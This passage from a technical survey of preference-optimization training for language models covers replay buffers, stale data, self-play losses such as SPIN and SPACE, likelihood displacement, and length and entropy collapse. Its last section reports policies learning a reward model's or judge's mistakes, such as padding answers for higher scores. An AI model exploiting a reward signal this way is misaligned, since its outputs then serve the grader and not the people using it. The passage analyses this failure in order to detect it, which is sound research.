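If training uses each pair once on average, and every pair in the buffer has the same chance of selection, about 37% of pairs leave the buffer without entering a batch, another 37% enter one batch, and the rest enter two or more. Without a buffer, training would use every pair exactly once.

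SAPO reduces this waste by making a pair's chance of selection inversely proportional to its use count. Taken literally, the rule gives an unused pair infinite weight. Each step adds 64 unused pairs and draws 64, so every batch would consist of the pairs just added, and the buffer would have no effect. Starting each count at 1 avoids this problem, so anyone reimplementing SAPO should check where the count starts. A new pair then has a weight of 1, which falls to 1/2 after one batch and 1/3 after two. By this calculation, about 27% of pairs leave the buffer unused, 50% enter one batch and 23% enter more. The rule spreads use more evenly but does little to reduce staleness, since the average age of a pair when used falls only from about 15 steps to 14.

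The calculation assumes a full buffer, but SAPO's buffer starts empty. The first batch can contain only the first 64 pairs, the second draws from 128, and so on. If all pairs in the buffer were equally likely to be selected, the earliest would each appear in about four batches before leaving the buffer. Taking use counts into account during selection reduces this imbalance, but the initial model's responses still get extra weight.

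The buffer also rarely holds two rejected responses to the same prompt. Each prompt comes up once per epoch, and its previous pair has almost always left the buffer before it comes up again. SAPO therefore mixes older responses to some prompts with newer responses to others, and usually has no record of how the policy's answer to any one prompt has changed.

### Labeling new pairs with the implicit reward

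A buffer can also hold pairs from a fixed dataset. DICE, the method introduced in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), replays such pairs alongside generated ones. It starts from a model already trained with DPO and uses that model's implicit reward to label new responses.

The implicit reward leaves out DPO's normalizing term $Z(x)$, but that term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it can't change their ranking. At the start of round $t$, the current model is $\pi_{t-1}$, and the reference for its last round of training was $\pi_{t-2}$. The score for a new response is therefore

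$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y|x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y|x)}.$$

In the first round, these two models are the DPO model and the SFT model it came from. The score measures how much the last round of training raised the response's probability. Using it assumes that what the model learned from its DPO pairs also applies to responses outside those pairs.

Each round has five steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
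2. The implicit reward scores them, minus a penalty for length.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
4. Pairs from the original preference dataset replace a set share of the new pairs.
5. The policy trains on 9,600 pairs for 300 steps of DPO, with its previous version as the reference.

The length penalty is necessary because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a long response can get a high score from many small increases. Without the penalty, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE subtracts $\alpha$ times the number of characters from each score, and sets $\alpha$ so that the average difference in length is close to zero. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.023 brought the difference to −21 characters. At that setting, a response 1,000 characters longer than another ranks higher only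 if its implicit reward is more than 23 points higher. The search for $\alpha$ requires no training, since changing $\alpha$ only changes which of the 16 responses form the pair.

Chen and colleagues compared the implicit reward with GPT-4o on 500 pairs of generated responses. The two agreed on 69.8% of the pairs, so GPT-4o would reverse about three labels in ten. Agreement with GPT-4o was 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6% for a public one trained on 555,000 comparisons. The comparison probably favors the implicit reward, because the 500 pairs came from DICE's own dataset, which pairs the responses that the implicit reward separates most clearly.

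### What the fixed pairs contributed

The experiments used two models, Zephyr-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B, that had already gone through DPO on the UltraFeedback dataset. The table gives their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Training pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | DICE | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |
| Zephyr | New responses, graded by the policy in words | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
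| Zephyr | Fixed pairs only | 12.69 | 13.40 | 4.96 | Not run |
| Llama-3 | DICE | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Llama-3 | New responses, graded by the policy in words | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |
| Llama-3 | Fixed pairs only | 18.20 | 20.22 | 21.04 | Not run |

DICE gained about 8 points on Zephyr and 9 on Llama-3 over two rounds, then lost most of the gain in a third. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts in every round and suspect that new prompts would have helped. When trained on fixed pairs alone, Zephyr fell to 4.96 in the second round, which they attribute to stale data and overfitting. Both models had already trained on these pairs before the experiment. Llama-3 still improved slightly on fixed pairs alone, so this training doesn't always make a model worse.

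The experiments varied the share of fixed pairs to find the best mixture. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard.

| Share of fixed pairs | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.88 | 17.6 | 26.93 | 39.1 |
| 10% | Not run | Not run | 27.55 | 39.1 |
| 25% | 17.87 | 16.1 | 24.78 | 33.3 |
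| 50% | 20.71 | 18.4 | 23.59 | 32.2 |
| 75% | 16.90 | 14.9 | 22.57 | 27.4 |
| 100% | 13.40 | 13.0 | 22.50 | 24.5 |

An even mixture of old pairs and generated data was best for Zephyr, but for Llama-3 the best share of old pairs was only 10%, which did barely better than using none. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the generated data, since a model that writes better responses needs fewer of the old pairs.

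These results give only weak support for replaying any fixed pairs. Zephyr did worse with 25% fixed pairs than with either 0% or 50%, which is hard to explain except as noise, and the Arena-Hard confidence intervals for 0% and 50% overlap. In Zephyr's first round, the fixed pairs added almost nothing: the even mixture scored 19.03 and generated pairs alone scored 18.88. The gap widened in the second round, when the even mixture reached 20.71 and the model trained only on generated pairs did not improve on its first-round score. This fits the idea that outside labels stop errors in the implicit reward from building up over rounds, but it is only one comparison. The evidence against using mostly fixed pairs is stronger, because both models did clearly worse on both benchmarks at 75% and 100%.

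The length correction mattered more than replay. After one round of training on generated pairs alone, Zephyr scored 13.32 without a length penalty, 18.88 with the chosen penalty and 14.40 with twice that penalty. Its responses averaged 2,570, 2,109 and 876 characters, respectively. Adding a length term to the DPO loss, the usual alternative, gave a score of at most 16.30.

DICE still needs a paired dataset. Its implicit reward comes from a first round of DPO on about 60,000 labeled pairs, and the replayed pairs are a sample of about 10,000 from the same dataset. (The paper calls these pairs human preference data, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4.) A developer who has only good responses can't use DICE without first finding comparisons. SAPO has less need for this kind of replay because a fixed response is already the chosen one in every pair.

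### How quickly stored answers go stale

In 2026, several groups tested replay in reinforcement learning with rewards from a program or a simulated environment. Most of this work builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the policy writes a group of answers to each question and a program marks each one right or wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. Training normally uses each answer once and then discards it.

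*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds a buffer that removes any answer older than 10 steps. The paper tests different age limits on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with one run each. Without replay, the model solved 27.6% of problems in five mathematics benchmarks at least once in 8 or 16 attempts. The figure rose to 29.6% with an age limit of one step and 32.4% with 10 steps, but limits of 30 and 60 steps gave 27.3% and 26.7%, no better than without replay.

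They limit age directly because GRPO discards groups in which every answer has the same reward, so the number of usable answers changes during training and a buffer of fixed capacity would hold data of varying ages. In SAPO, a fixed capacity and an age limit are equivalent as long as every step adds the same number of pairs. They would no longer be equivalent if a developer dropped pairs in which the teacher had reproduced the original segment. Such pairs would become more common as the policy improved, so fewer new pairs would enter a fixed-capacity buffer and the old ones would stay longer.

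Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, give a statistical reason for old answers to lose value. To learn from an answer that an older policy wrote, a policy-gradient method weights it by the importance ratio $\rho$, the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. As the policies move apart, a few answers get very large weights and most get weights near zero. The effective sample size (ESS) expresses the loss as the number of fresh answers that would be equally informative. For $n$ stored answers,

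$$\text{ESS} = \frac{n}{1+\operatorname{Var}(\rho)} \;\le\; n\,e^{-D},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies. At a divergence of 1, a thousand stored answers are worth at most 368 fresh ones, and at a divergence of 3, at most 50.

Ma and colleagues assume that the divergence grows steadily with age and multiply each answer's priority by $\exp(-\text{age}/500)$, which halves it about every 347 updates. They compared peak scores on seven tasks. Prioritized replay without this decay scored below training without replay on every task, though sometimes only slightly. With the decay, it scored highest on all seven. On a task that requires searching for facts, the model answered 51% of questions correctly without replay, 34% with ordinary prioritized replay and 74% with the decay. On a text-based navigation task and a set of geometry questions, the gain was less than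 one percentage point.

The two papers suggest very different limits for SAPO. A maximum age of 10 steps would remove about two-thirds of its buffer, whereas a priority that halves every 347 updates would leave a 31-step-old pair with almost the same priority as a new one. A step can change a model a lot or very little, depending on the learning rate, the batch and the task. When Ma and colleagues slowed the decay in their method from 500 to 1,500 updates, training failed on a box-pushing puzzle but still did better than training without replay on a navigation task. A developer should therefore measure how far the policy has moved from the model that generated the stored responses, and set the age limit from that.

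### Fresh data in every batch

Yoo and colleagues' method puts every new answer in the next batch and adds one stored answer for every two new ones. The alternative, used in DQN, is to draw the whole batch from a single pool of new and stored answers. With the same priorities and total batch size, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 51.0% of problems at least once when every batch included all the new answers, and 39.1% when the batches came from the pool. Without replay, it solved 40.9%. Pooling made little difference to the smallest model's average accuracy, so the problem may grow with model size.

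SAPO samples its training batches from a replay buffer. When 64 of the 2,000 pairs in the buffer are new, a batch of 64 contains only two or three new pairs on average. Training on all the new pairs plus 32 from the buffer would be an easy change to test, and it would guarantee that every generated pair is used at least once.

This comparison used one run per setting, so the gains from Yoo and colleagues' full method are less certain than they appear. Over three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 27.8% without replay to 29.4% with the full method, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points for the replay runs. Two simpler versions of replay scored 26.9% and 26.0%, both lower than training without replay. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy did not improve.

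Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Buffer Matters*, are even more cautious with old answers. Their method reuses answers only to fill gaps in a batch, and takes them only from groups from the last three steps that had a moderate success rate. For questions that the policy mostly failed, it discards the old answers and has the current policy try again every few steps. If the policy now answers more of them correctly, but not all, the new answers join the batch.

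On a number puzzle, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 49.4% with GRPO and 60.3% with this method. It scored 47.8% without the repeated questions and 51.6% without the reused answers. On geometry problems, removing either part lowered the score below GRPO's, perhaps because the method also discards groups with uniform rewards and then has too little data to fill a batch. On both tasks, removing the repeated questions hurt more than removing the reused answers. SAPO already writes a new rejected response each time a prompt comes up. A developer could extend this by returning sooner to prompts where the policy still favors the rejected response.

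### Choosing which examples to replay

Yoo and colleagues give priority to answers with large advantages, positive or negative. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, and rewards are +1 and −1, the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. The correct answer therefore has seven times the priority of each wrong one. The method uses the square root of this priority, so the correct answer is about 2.6 times as likely to enter a batch as any one wrong answer. In single runs, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 32.4% of problems at least once with this method, compared with 29.0% when every stored answer was equally likely to be chosen.

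*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the only one of these 2026 experiments that uses preference pairs. Its method, ComPO, improves a model without computing the gradient of a preference loss. ComPO makes around 1,800 small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. It then combines the results into a single direction and moves the weights in that direction. It does this on pairs whose two responses have similar probabilities under the reference model, because DPO can make the chosen response less probable in such pairs.

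ComPO's online version also generates responses, but only to measure how far the policy has drifted from the reference and to shorten the step if the drift is too large. Its replay buffer holds batches of fixed pairs on which more than 20% of the random changes helped. Every 50 steps, the successful batches from the last 50 steps replace the buffer's contents. When the method reuses a batch, it tries new random changes on it.

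Adding replay raised all three reported scores on each of three models. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.43 to 18.57 on Qwen3-4B, from 12.70 to 13.05 on Llama-3.2-3B and from 42.07 to 42.55 on Gemma-3-4B. The consistent direction is encouraging, but these are single results, and the gains could be partly or wholly noise. In the paper's repeated runs of the offline method on another model, the same measure had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1 point. The experiment tests which fixed pairs are worth repeating, so it has little bearing on how long to keep generated responses.

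### Why DPO may tolerate older data

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) classifies DPO as an alternative to reinforcement learning, a distinction that matters for replay. A policy-gradient method estimates how to raise the average reward of the answers that the current policy generates, so answers from an older policy are samples from the wrong distribution. DPO fits a classifier to labeled pairs, and the better response in a pair remains better regardless of where the responses came from or how much the policy has changed. The DPO loss contains no importance ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the data, so the argument about effective sample size does not apply to it directly.

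DPO also adjusts the weight of a stored pair automatically, because the weight depends on the current margin. A pair the policy has already learned has little effect when it comes up again. Suppose instead that GRPO stores the correct answer from the group of eight, with its advantage of 2.65, and the policy later gets seven of eight attempts right. A correct answer would now have an advantage of only 0.38, but the stored value is still 2.65, so the update weights the answer seven times too heavily.

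This protection weakens if the reference model changes, because each update gives old pairs their full weight again. The DPO version of SAPO therefore loses part of this protection. Keeping pairs in the buffer longer is probably safer with a frozen reference model, or with one that changes only every few hundred steps.

For SAPO, old pairs may even have more reliable labels than new ones. The method assumes that the dataset's response is better than the teacher's, which is more likely to be true when the teacher's response came from an earlier, weaker model than from an improved one, whose responses may be as good as the dataset's. However, the policy gains little from learning to avoid mistakes it no longer makes.

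Prioritizing replay by learning signal is riskier in SAPO than in GRPO. When a program has checked the answer, a surprising success is real information. The closest equivalent in DPO is a pair that the policy orders incorrectly, but in SAPO this may mean that the teacher's segment was better than the original. Prioritizing such pairs would then train the policy repeatedly on wrong labels. For this reason, SeRA does the opposite and discards pairs with small margins. SAPO's use counts avoid the problem because they don't depend on what a pair contains.

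None of this shows that DPO tolerates old data well in practice. Zephyr collapsed when trained with DPO on fixed pairs, but it had also seen those pairs before, so the effects of staleness and overfitting can't be separated. Yoo and colleagues make no claim about human feedback or learned reward models, and the rewards in Ma and colleagues' tasks all come from an environment or a known answer.

### Settings to try first

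The simplest starting point is to train on each new pair once, with no buffer. A developer can then add a buffer and vary the lifetime of its pairs, for example 10, 30 and 100 steps, with the capacity set to the lifetime times the number of new pairs per step. Every run should have the same number of updates and the same number of new pairs, since otherwise extra training could change the score. Drawing more pairs from the buffer at each step than are added would save generation time, but that change needs a separate test.

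Every batch should include all the new pairs, plus about half as many from the buffer. Sampling the buffer uniformly, or by use counts that start at 1, is safer than prioritizing pairs by margin unless graders have checked a sample of the high-priority pairs. A developer who also has labeled pairs could make them 10% of each batch and compare the results with using none.

If the buffer stores the log-probability that the generating model gave each rejected response, the developer can measure staleness directly by grouping the pairs by age and comparing the stored values with the current policy's log-probabilities. If the policy gives the older responses far lower probabilities than the generating model did, and already orders nearly all of those pairs correctly, the buffer is probably keeping pairs too long. The ordering should use log-ratios to the original SFT model, because a moving reference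 would hide progress made before its last refresh.

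## How the training signal fails and how to notice

Adjusting the teacher or the buffer can't fix training if the pairs no longer contain useful information or their labels are wrong. The DPO loss can fall while the responses get worse, so it is not a reliable way to detect these problems. Measures such as response length and the probability of the chosen response are easy to record and usually change early enough for a developer to act.

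### The vanishing gap

Self-play fine-tuning teaches the policy to separate given responses from its own, which becomes harder as the policy improves. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, consider the extreme case in which the generated response $y'$ is the same text as the given response $y$. SPIN's loss on that pair is

$$\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right) = \ell(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.69,$$

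whatever the weights $\theta$ are. If every pair were like this, any weights at all would minimize the loss, and nothing would hold the policy in place. Wang and colleagues blame this for SPIN's instability in later rounds.

Their argument holds only if the texts are identical, which is a stricter condition than matching distributions. The earlier proof about SPIN showed that once the distributions match, either of two different answers is equally likely to be the chosen one. With unlimited data, SPIN's loss therefore still has a minimum at the current policy.

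With limited data, the minimum of the loss can move a long way. Suppose the policy is evenly split between two equally good answers, and one happens to be chosen in 55% of the pairs that contain both. The loss is then lowest at a margin of 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that margin corresponds to a difference of 2 between the log-ratios, which would take the policy from an even split to 88–12. Training usually stops well short of the exact minimum, but once there is no real difference between the two sets of responses, the policy can learn only from sampling noise.

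SPACE, short for self-play via noise contrastive estimation, scores given and generated responses separately. With $r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_t(y|x)$ and $\mu$ generated responses for each given one, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma_\mu(r(y)) + \mu \log \sigma_{1/\mu}(-r(y'))\big], \qquad \sigma_\mu(z) = \frac{1}{1+\mu e^{-z}}.$$

The main experiments use $\mu = 1$, which makes this an ordinary classifier that gives positive scores to given responses and negative scores to generated ones. When the two texts are identical, the loss rises from 1.39 at $r = 0$ to 1.63 at $r = \pm 1$. It therefore penalizes any change in that response's probability, whereas SPIN's loss stays the same.

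Wang and colleagues prove that the policy that minimizes this loss matches the distribution of the given responses, and that a policy that already matches it still does after another round. The proofs assume unlimited data, a model that can represent the distribution exactly, and full minimization of the loss in every round. Under those assumptions one round is enough, so the theorems can't explain gains over several rounds. The second result also holds for SPIN's exact solution.

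The first result does distinguish the two methods. Each round of SPIN, if solved exactly, multiplies the policy's error in the log-odds between two answers by $1 - 1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the error disappears in one round. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it becomes nine times as large and changes sign, so the policy would swing back and forth across its target by growing amounts. Incomplete training dampens these swings, but they are another possible cause of SPIN's instability. Running SPIN with $\lambda = 1$ would be an easy way to test this.

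The experiments used 50,000 UltraChat examples and two 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives average scores over ten benchmarks.

| Model | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral-7B | SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr-7B | SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
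| Zephyr-7B | SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |

SPIN peaked in the third round on both models (iteration 2 in the paper, which counts from zero) and then lost up to one point, while SPACE kept improving. On Zephyr, the decline fits a gap that slowly closes. On Mistral, SPIN's average had already dropped below its starting point in the second round, and its GSM8K score went from 38 to 33, 40 and 35 in successive rounds, which looks more like general instability.

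Li and colleagues compared the same two methods over three rounds with five random seeds. SPACE finished 0.9 points ahead of SPIN on Qwen3-4B and about 0.3 points ahead on Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B. Their four benchmarks leave out arithmetic and instruction following, where SPACE had gained most, and three rounds are too few to show the later decline. SPACE seems the better choice for self-play, but its advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table.

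A falling gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) can be misleading because two opposite problems can cause it. If the responses in each pair have become indistinguishable, the loss stays near 0.69. If the policy separates every pair so easily that the pairs get almost no weight in the gradient, the loss approaches zero. In Li and colleagues' SPIN runs, the gradient norm started near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001. They also found very large implicit rewards, so their runs probably had the second problem.

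### Can older rejected responses keep the gap open?

A buffer of older rejected responses should delay the vanishing gap, because an earlier model's responses are easier to distinguish from the given ones. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tests a buffer like SAPO's against the problem. The delay would also be short, because SAPO's buffer covers about a quarter of an epoch. Soon after the policy stopped improving, the buffered responses would be similar to its current ones.

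A second paper from the SPACE group keeps much older responses. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, introduce T-SPIN, which stores one response $y_0$ per prompt from the initial model and trains on

$$\ell\big(\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_\theta(y'|x)\big) + 0.1\,\ell\big(\log \pi_\theta(y'|x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_0|x)\big).$$

The second term trains the policy to favor its recent responses over its original ones, and this difference remains even if the first term no longer provides a signal. On Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN's average over ten benchmarks rose in every round and finished at 43.47, compared with 41.79 without the second term. But the difference was already large in the first round that used the term (42.56 against 39.45), long before the gap between given and generated responses could have closed, so the old responses probably help in some other way too.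 T-SPIN also compares them with newer generated responses, while a buffer would pair them with the given ones.

Alami and colleagues come closer to testing a buffer by mixing responses from the last two models. Over three rounds, the leaderboard average rose from 46.65 to 47.60 with the mixture and stayed between 46.57 and 46.69 without it. Both versions drew on the same base model in the first round, yet their GSM8K scores differed by 1.1 points, which suggests how large the noise is. By the third round, the GSM8K difference was 3.1 points, which accounts for more than half of the gap in the averages. The small Gemma model was probably still far from matching its data, so the mixture may have helped by adding variety.

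Old responses also mostly contain mistakes that the policy no longer makes, so the loss keeps updating the policy without showing it how to improve. In SPACE's experiments, training for extra epochs on the first round's generated responses raised scores at first, but they soon leveled off below the score achieved by regenerating the responses. If the policy really has matched its data, the remedy is to stop training or find better data. In the ORPO version of SAPO, the loss never becomes constant because the SFT term remains, so training would gradually turn into ordinary fine-tuning on the given responses.

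### Rejected responses that are as good as the chosen ones

Long before the policy matches the whole dataset, some of its responses will be as good as the given ones or better, but self-play still labels them as rejected. In the egg example, this happened with "Keep it there for twelve minutes."

The DPO loss gives mislabeled pairs extra weight because a pair's weight increases as the policy disagrees more strongly with its label. Suppose the policy prefers the chosen response by a margin of 3 in correctly labeled pairs and the rejected response by the same margin in mislabeled ones. Each correct pair then has a weight of 0.047 and each mislabeled pair has a weight of 0.953, about 20 times as much. If only 5% of the labels are wrong, those pairs have slightly more total weight in the gradient than the other 95%.

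The fixed reward targets in Li and colleagues' SPIF limit the damage. It minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\beta\, r(y) - R\big]^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\beta\, r(y') + R\big]^2$$

along with a term that keeps the policy close to its previous version. The logistic loss always falls a little further as the margin grows, so it never stops pushing. Here, the push stops when a given response reaches $R$ or a generated one reaches $-R$, and it reverses beyond that point. SPIF still trains on the wrong label, and its pull is strongest when a response is far from its target, but it limits how far that label can move the policy. Its gains over SPIN came with gradient norms between 10 and 100. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from wrong labels, because Li and colleagues didn't count them.

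Judges make similar mistakes on close calls. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that PairRM, a small preference model, often predicted a near-certain win even when two responses had almost the same meaning. The study looked at PairRM's role in SPPO (self-play preference optimization), where the policy writes five responses to a prompt and PairRM estimates how often each would win. Training then moves each response's log-ratio toward a target based on its estimated win rate. Unlike SPIN, SPPO doesn't use given responses.

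S-SPPO measures how similar two responses are with a separate embedding model, which turns each text into a vector. If their similarity is $S$ and the estimated win rate is $p$, the new target is

$$p_c = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-S)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

When two responses have a similarity of 0.95, a win rate of 90% becomes 52%, so the pair has almost no effect. On Llama-3-8B, this adjustment alone raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds from 44.8% to 46.2%. Adding a term that pushes the model's internal representations of the two responses apart raised it to 47.5%.

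The same filter could do harm in SAPO. "Leave it there for eleven minutes" and "Leave it there for four minutes" differ by one word, and the policy needs to learn that difference. The filter would discard this pair along with the harmless paraphrases. It is safer to repeat the blind comparison of given and generated responses as the policy improves. With 300 pairs, the standard error is under 3 percentage points. If the generated response wins a third of the time, the developer could drop the prompts on which it wins, or let a judge assign the labels from then on.

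### Likelihood displacement

Even with correct labels, DPO can make the chosen response less probable, which researchers call likelihood displacement. The loss still falls as long as the rejected response's log-probability drops more than the chosen one's.

A small model with one adjustable weight shows how this can happen. Suppose that a policy can answer the egg question in three ways and that its weight controls only how much it favors exact figures. The chosen answer contains one figure, the rejected answer contains two, and a vague third answer contains none. All three start out equally likely. The only way for training to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one is to lower the weight, which penalizes the chosen answer too. Lowering it by 1 has this effect:

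| Answer | Exact figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: "Eleven minutes." | 1 | 33% | 24% |
| Rejected: "Four minutes at 80 degrees." | 2 | 33% | 9% |
| In no pair: "It depends on the egg." | 0 | 33% | 67% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin rises from 0 to 0.1 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64, so training appears to be working. But the policy now gives the vague answer, which nobody has rated, two-thirds of the time. A language model has billions of weights, so it can usually separate answers in more than one way, but similar responses share many of the features those weights control.

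Research on displacement supports this account. In their work on ComPO, Chen and colleagues cite evidence linking displacement to pairs whose responses the model represents similarly. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a "semantic spillover" effect, in which a single training step also made responses similar to the chosen one more probable but hardly changed the probability of unrelated ones. In the same way, making a rejected response less probable can also lower the probability of a chosen response that resembles it. The two responses in a SAPO pair are especially similar because they share an opening and sometimes an ending, which adds to the problem with segment C.

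*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked both responses during DPO and found that the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly, then declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout. A check early in training could therefore miss the decline in the chosen response. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for both probabilities to go to zero and looks for losses that prevent it.

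Self-play can have the same problem. In the first round of SPIN, Wang and colleagues saw the margin grow while the implicit rewards of both responses fell. Under SPACE, the given responses' rewards rose in the first round and stayed near zero in later ones, because the loss raises them directly. In the T-SPIN experiments, the given response had the higher implicit reward but the lower probability in nearly half of SPIN's training examples. This second finding is less worrying than it sounds, because a model usually assigns high probability to text it has just generated. A given response can therefore become much more likely and still be less likely than the model's own.

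The usual remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen response, but it doesn't always help. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from one in online and semi-online DPO on math problems, which they attribute to the chosen responses losing little probability anyway. Their policy had written those responses itself, at most about 100 updates earlier. SAPO takes its chosen responses from a dataset, so its DPO version is closer to SPIN and more likely to need the term. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that a length-normalized version of the term can favor short responses.

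A fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always harmful, since the policy may be moving toward a better wording of the same answer. Sampling fresh responses after a fall shows what has replaced the chosen one. The baseline should be the original SFT model, since a reference model that is updated during training would hide earlier declines.

### Length and entropy collapse

In online training, the policy's outputs become its next training data, so a change in style can reinforce itself. Lanchantin and colleagues saw this when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with online DPO, using correct answers as chosen responses and incorrect ones as rejected. When they kept the reference model frozen as the generator changed, response lengths collapsed and the reward on validation problems fell with them. Training faster also made this collapse more likely.

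They suspect that the policy's mixture of very short and very long responses contributed to the collapse. The frozen reference may have made this worse. As the policy moves away from the reference, long responses can build up large log-ratios, and the margin may come to depend more on length than on correctness. Updating the reference resets the log-ratios. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it shows that a frozen reference isn't always the safe choice in online training.

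Responses can also grow longer, as they did steadily when Lanchantin and colleagues trained on general requests with a reward model. Copying the policy into a self-distillation teacher at the wrong time can produce endless repetition. Average length alone may hide the start of a collapse when some responses are very short and others very long, so it is worth recording the share of each too.

A policy can also become too predictable while its average response length stays the same. Entropy measures the policy's uncertainty about the next token. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99–1 choice has 0.06. In the math experiments, entropy fell substantially with online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO. It didn't appear to fall with offline DPO, but Lanchantin and colleagues measured it on the training responses. Those came from the starting model, so a fall could have gone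 unnoticed. Entropy fell less in training on general requests.

Low entropy leaves fewer useful pairs. If a policy is right half the time, a group of eight attempts will almost always include both a correct and an incorrect answer. If it is right 95% of the time, only about a third of groups will include both, and the rest produce no pair. Some of this loss is the result of learning, but a policy that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer will also stop producing the alternatives needed to correct it. Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding a reward for entropy to the loss and found it hard to keep entropy stable, so there is no well-tested remedy yet.

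They had more success with sudden divergence, which they saw often in DPO training. It became less common when they raised epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer. Adam divides the average recent gradient for each weight by its typical size plus epsilon, so if epsilon is much smaller than the gradient, a tiny gradient can cause nearly as large an update as a big one. With an epsilon of $10^{-8}$, a steady gradient of $10^{-7}$ produces 91% of a full step. With $10^{-6}$, it produces 9%, while a gradient of $10^{-5}$ still produces 91%. These values are illustrative, and the best setting depends on the model and the loss.

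Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that a small epsilon lets noise drive the updates when the true gradient is close to zero. If so, a small epsilon would also make a vanishing gap more dangerous. The SPACE experiments used RMSProp, another optimizer that rescales gradients by their typical size, so raising its epsilon might have made SPIN more stable as well. A higher epsilon slows training, but a higher learning rate or a change in gradient clipping can offset this.

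### Learning a judge's mistakes

Methods that use a judge or a reward model do not assume that the given response is better, but the policy gradually learns whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes. In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs on general requests, the policy learned to write longer answers because the reward model favored them. The same training lowered accuracy on a set of math problems from 47% to 35%. To address the length problem, they chose the checkpoint with the highest reward after correcting for length. Mixing in math problems with checkable answers prevented the drop in accuracy.

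The S-SPPO experiments show how the problem develops over several rounds. They compared four losses on Mistral-7B, with PairRM as a fixed judge and new prompts in every round. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and average response lengths in characters.

| Loss | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length at start | Length after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 | 1,676 | 2,189 |
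| IPO | 17.1 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 1,676 | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 17.1 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 | 1,676 | 2,163 |
| S-SPPO | 17.1 | 24.3 | 28.2 | 30.8 | 1,676 | 2,326 |

IPO shows the clearest sign of over-optimization. In its second round, the ordinary win rate rose from 20.8% to 23.4% while the length-controlled rate fell, so the apparent improvement came from longer answers. DPO gained little after its first round, and its MT-Bench score was already lower than the starting model's (7.02 versus 7.51). A developer tracking only the ordinary win rate would have missed both problems.

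SPPO kept improving with the same judge, so a fixed judge doesn't always cause a plateau by the third round. One likely reason is that SPPO trains toward a limited target, while DPO keeps pushing the two responses apart. But on Llama-3-8B, SPPO's AlpacaEval 2 score rose over three rounds while its Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 and its MT-Bench score from 8.01 to 7.93. Chen and colleagues call the Arena-Hard result a severe collapse, which is too strong for a drop of 1.2 points, but the disagreement between benchmarks is still a useful warning.

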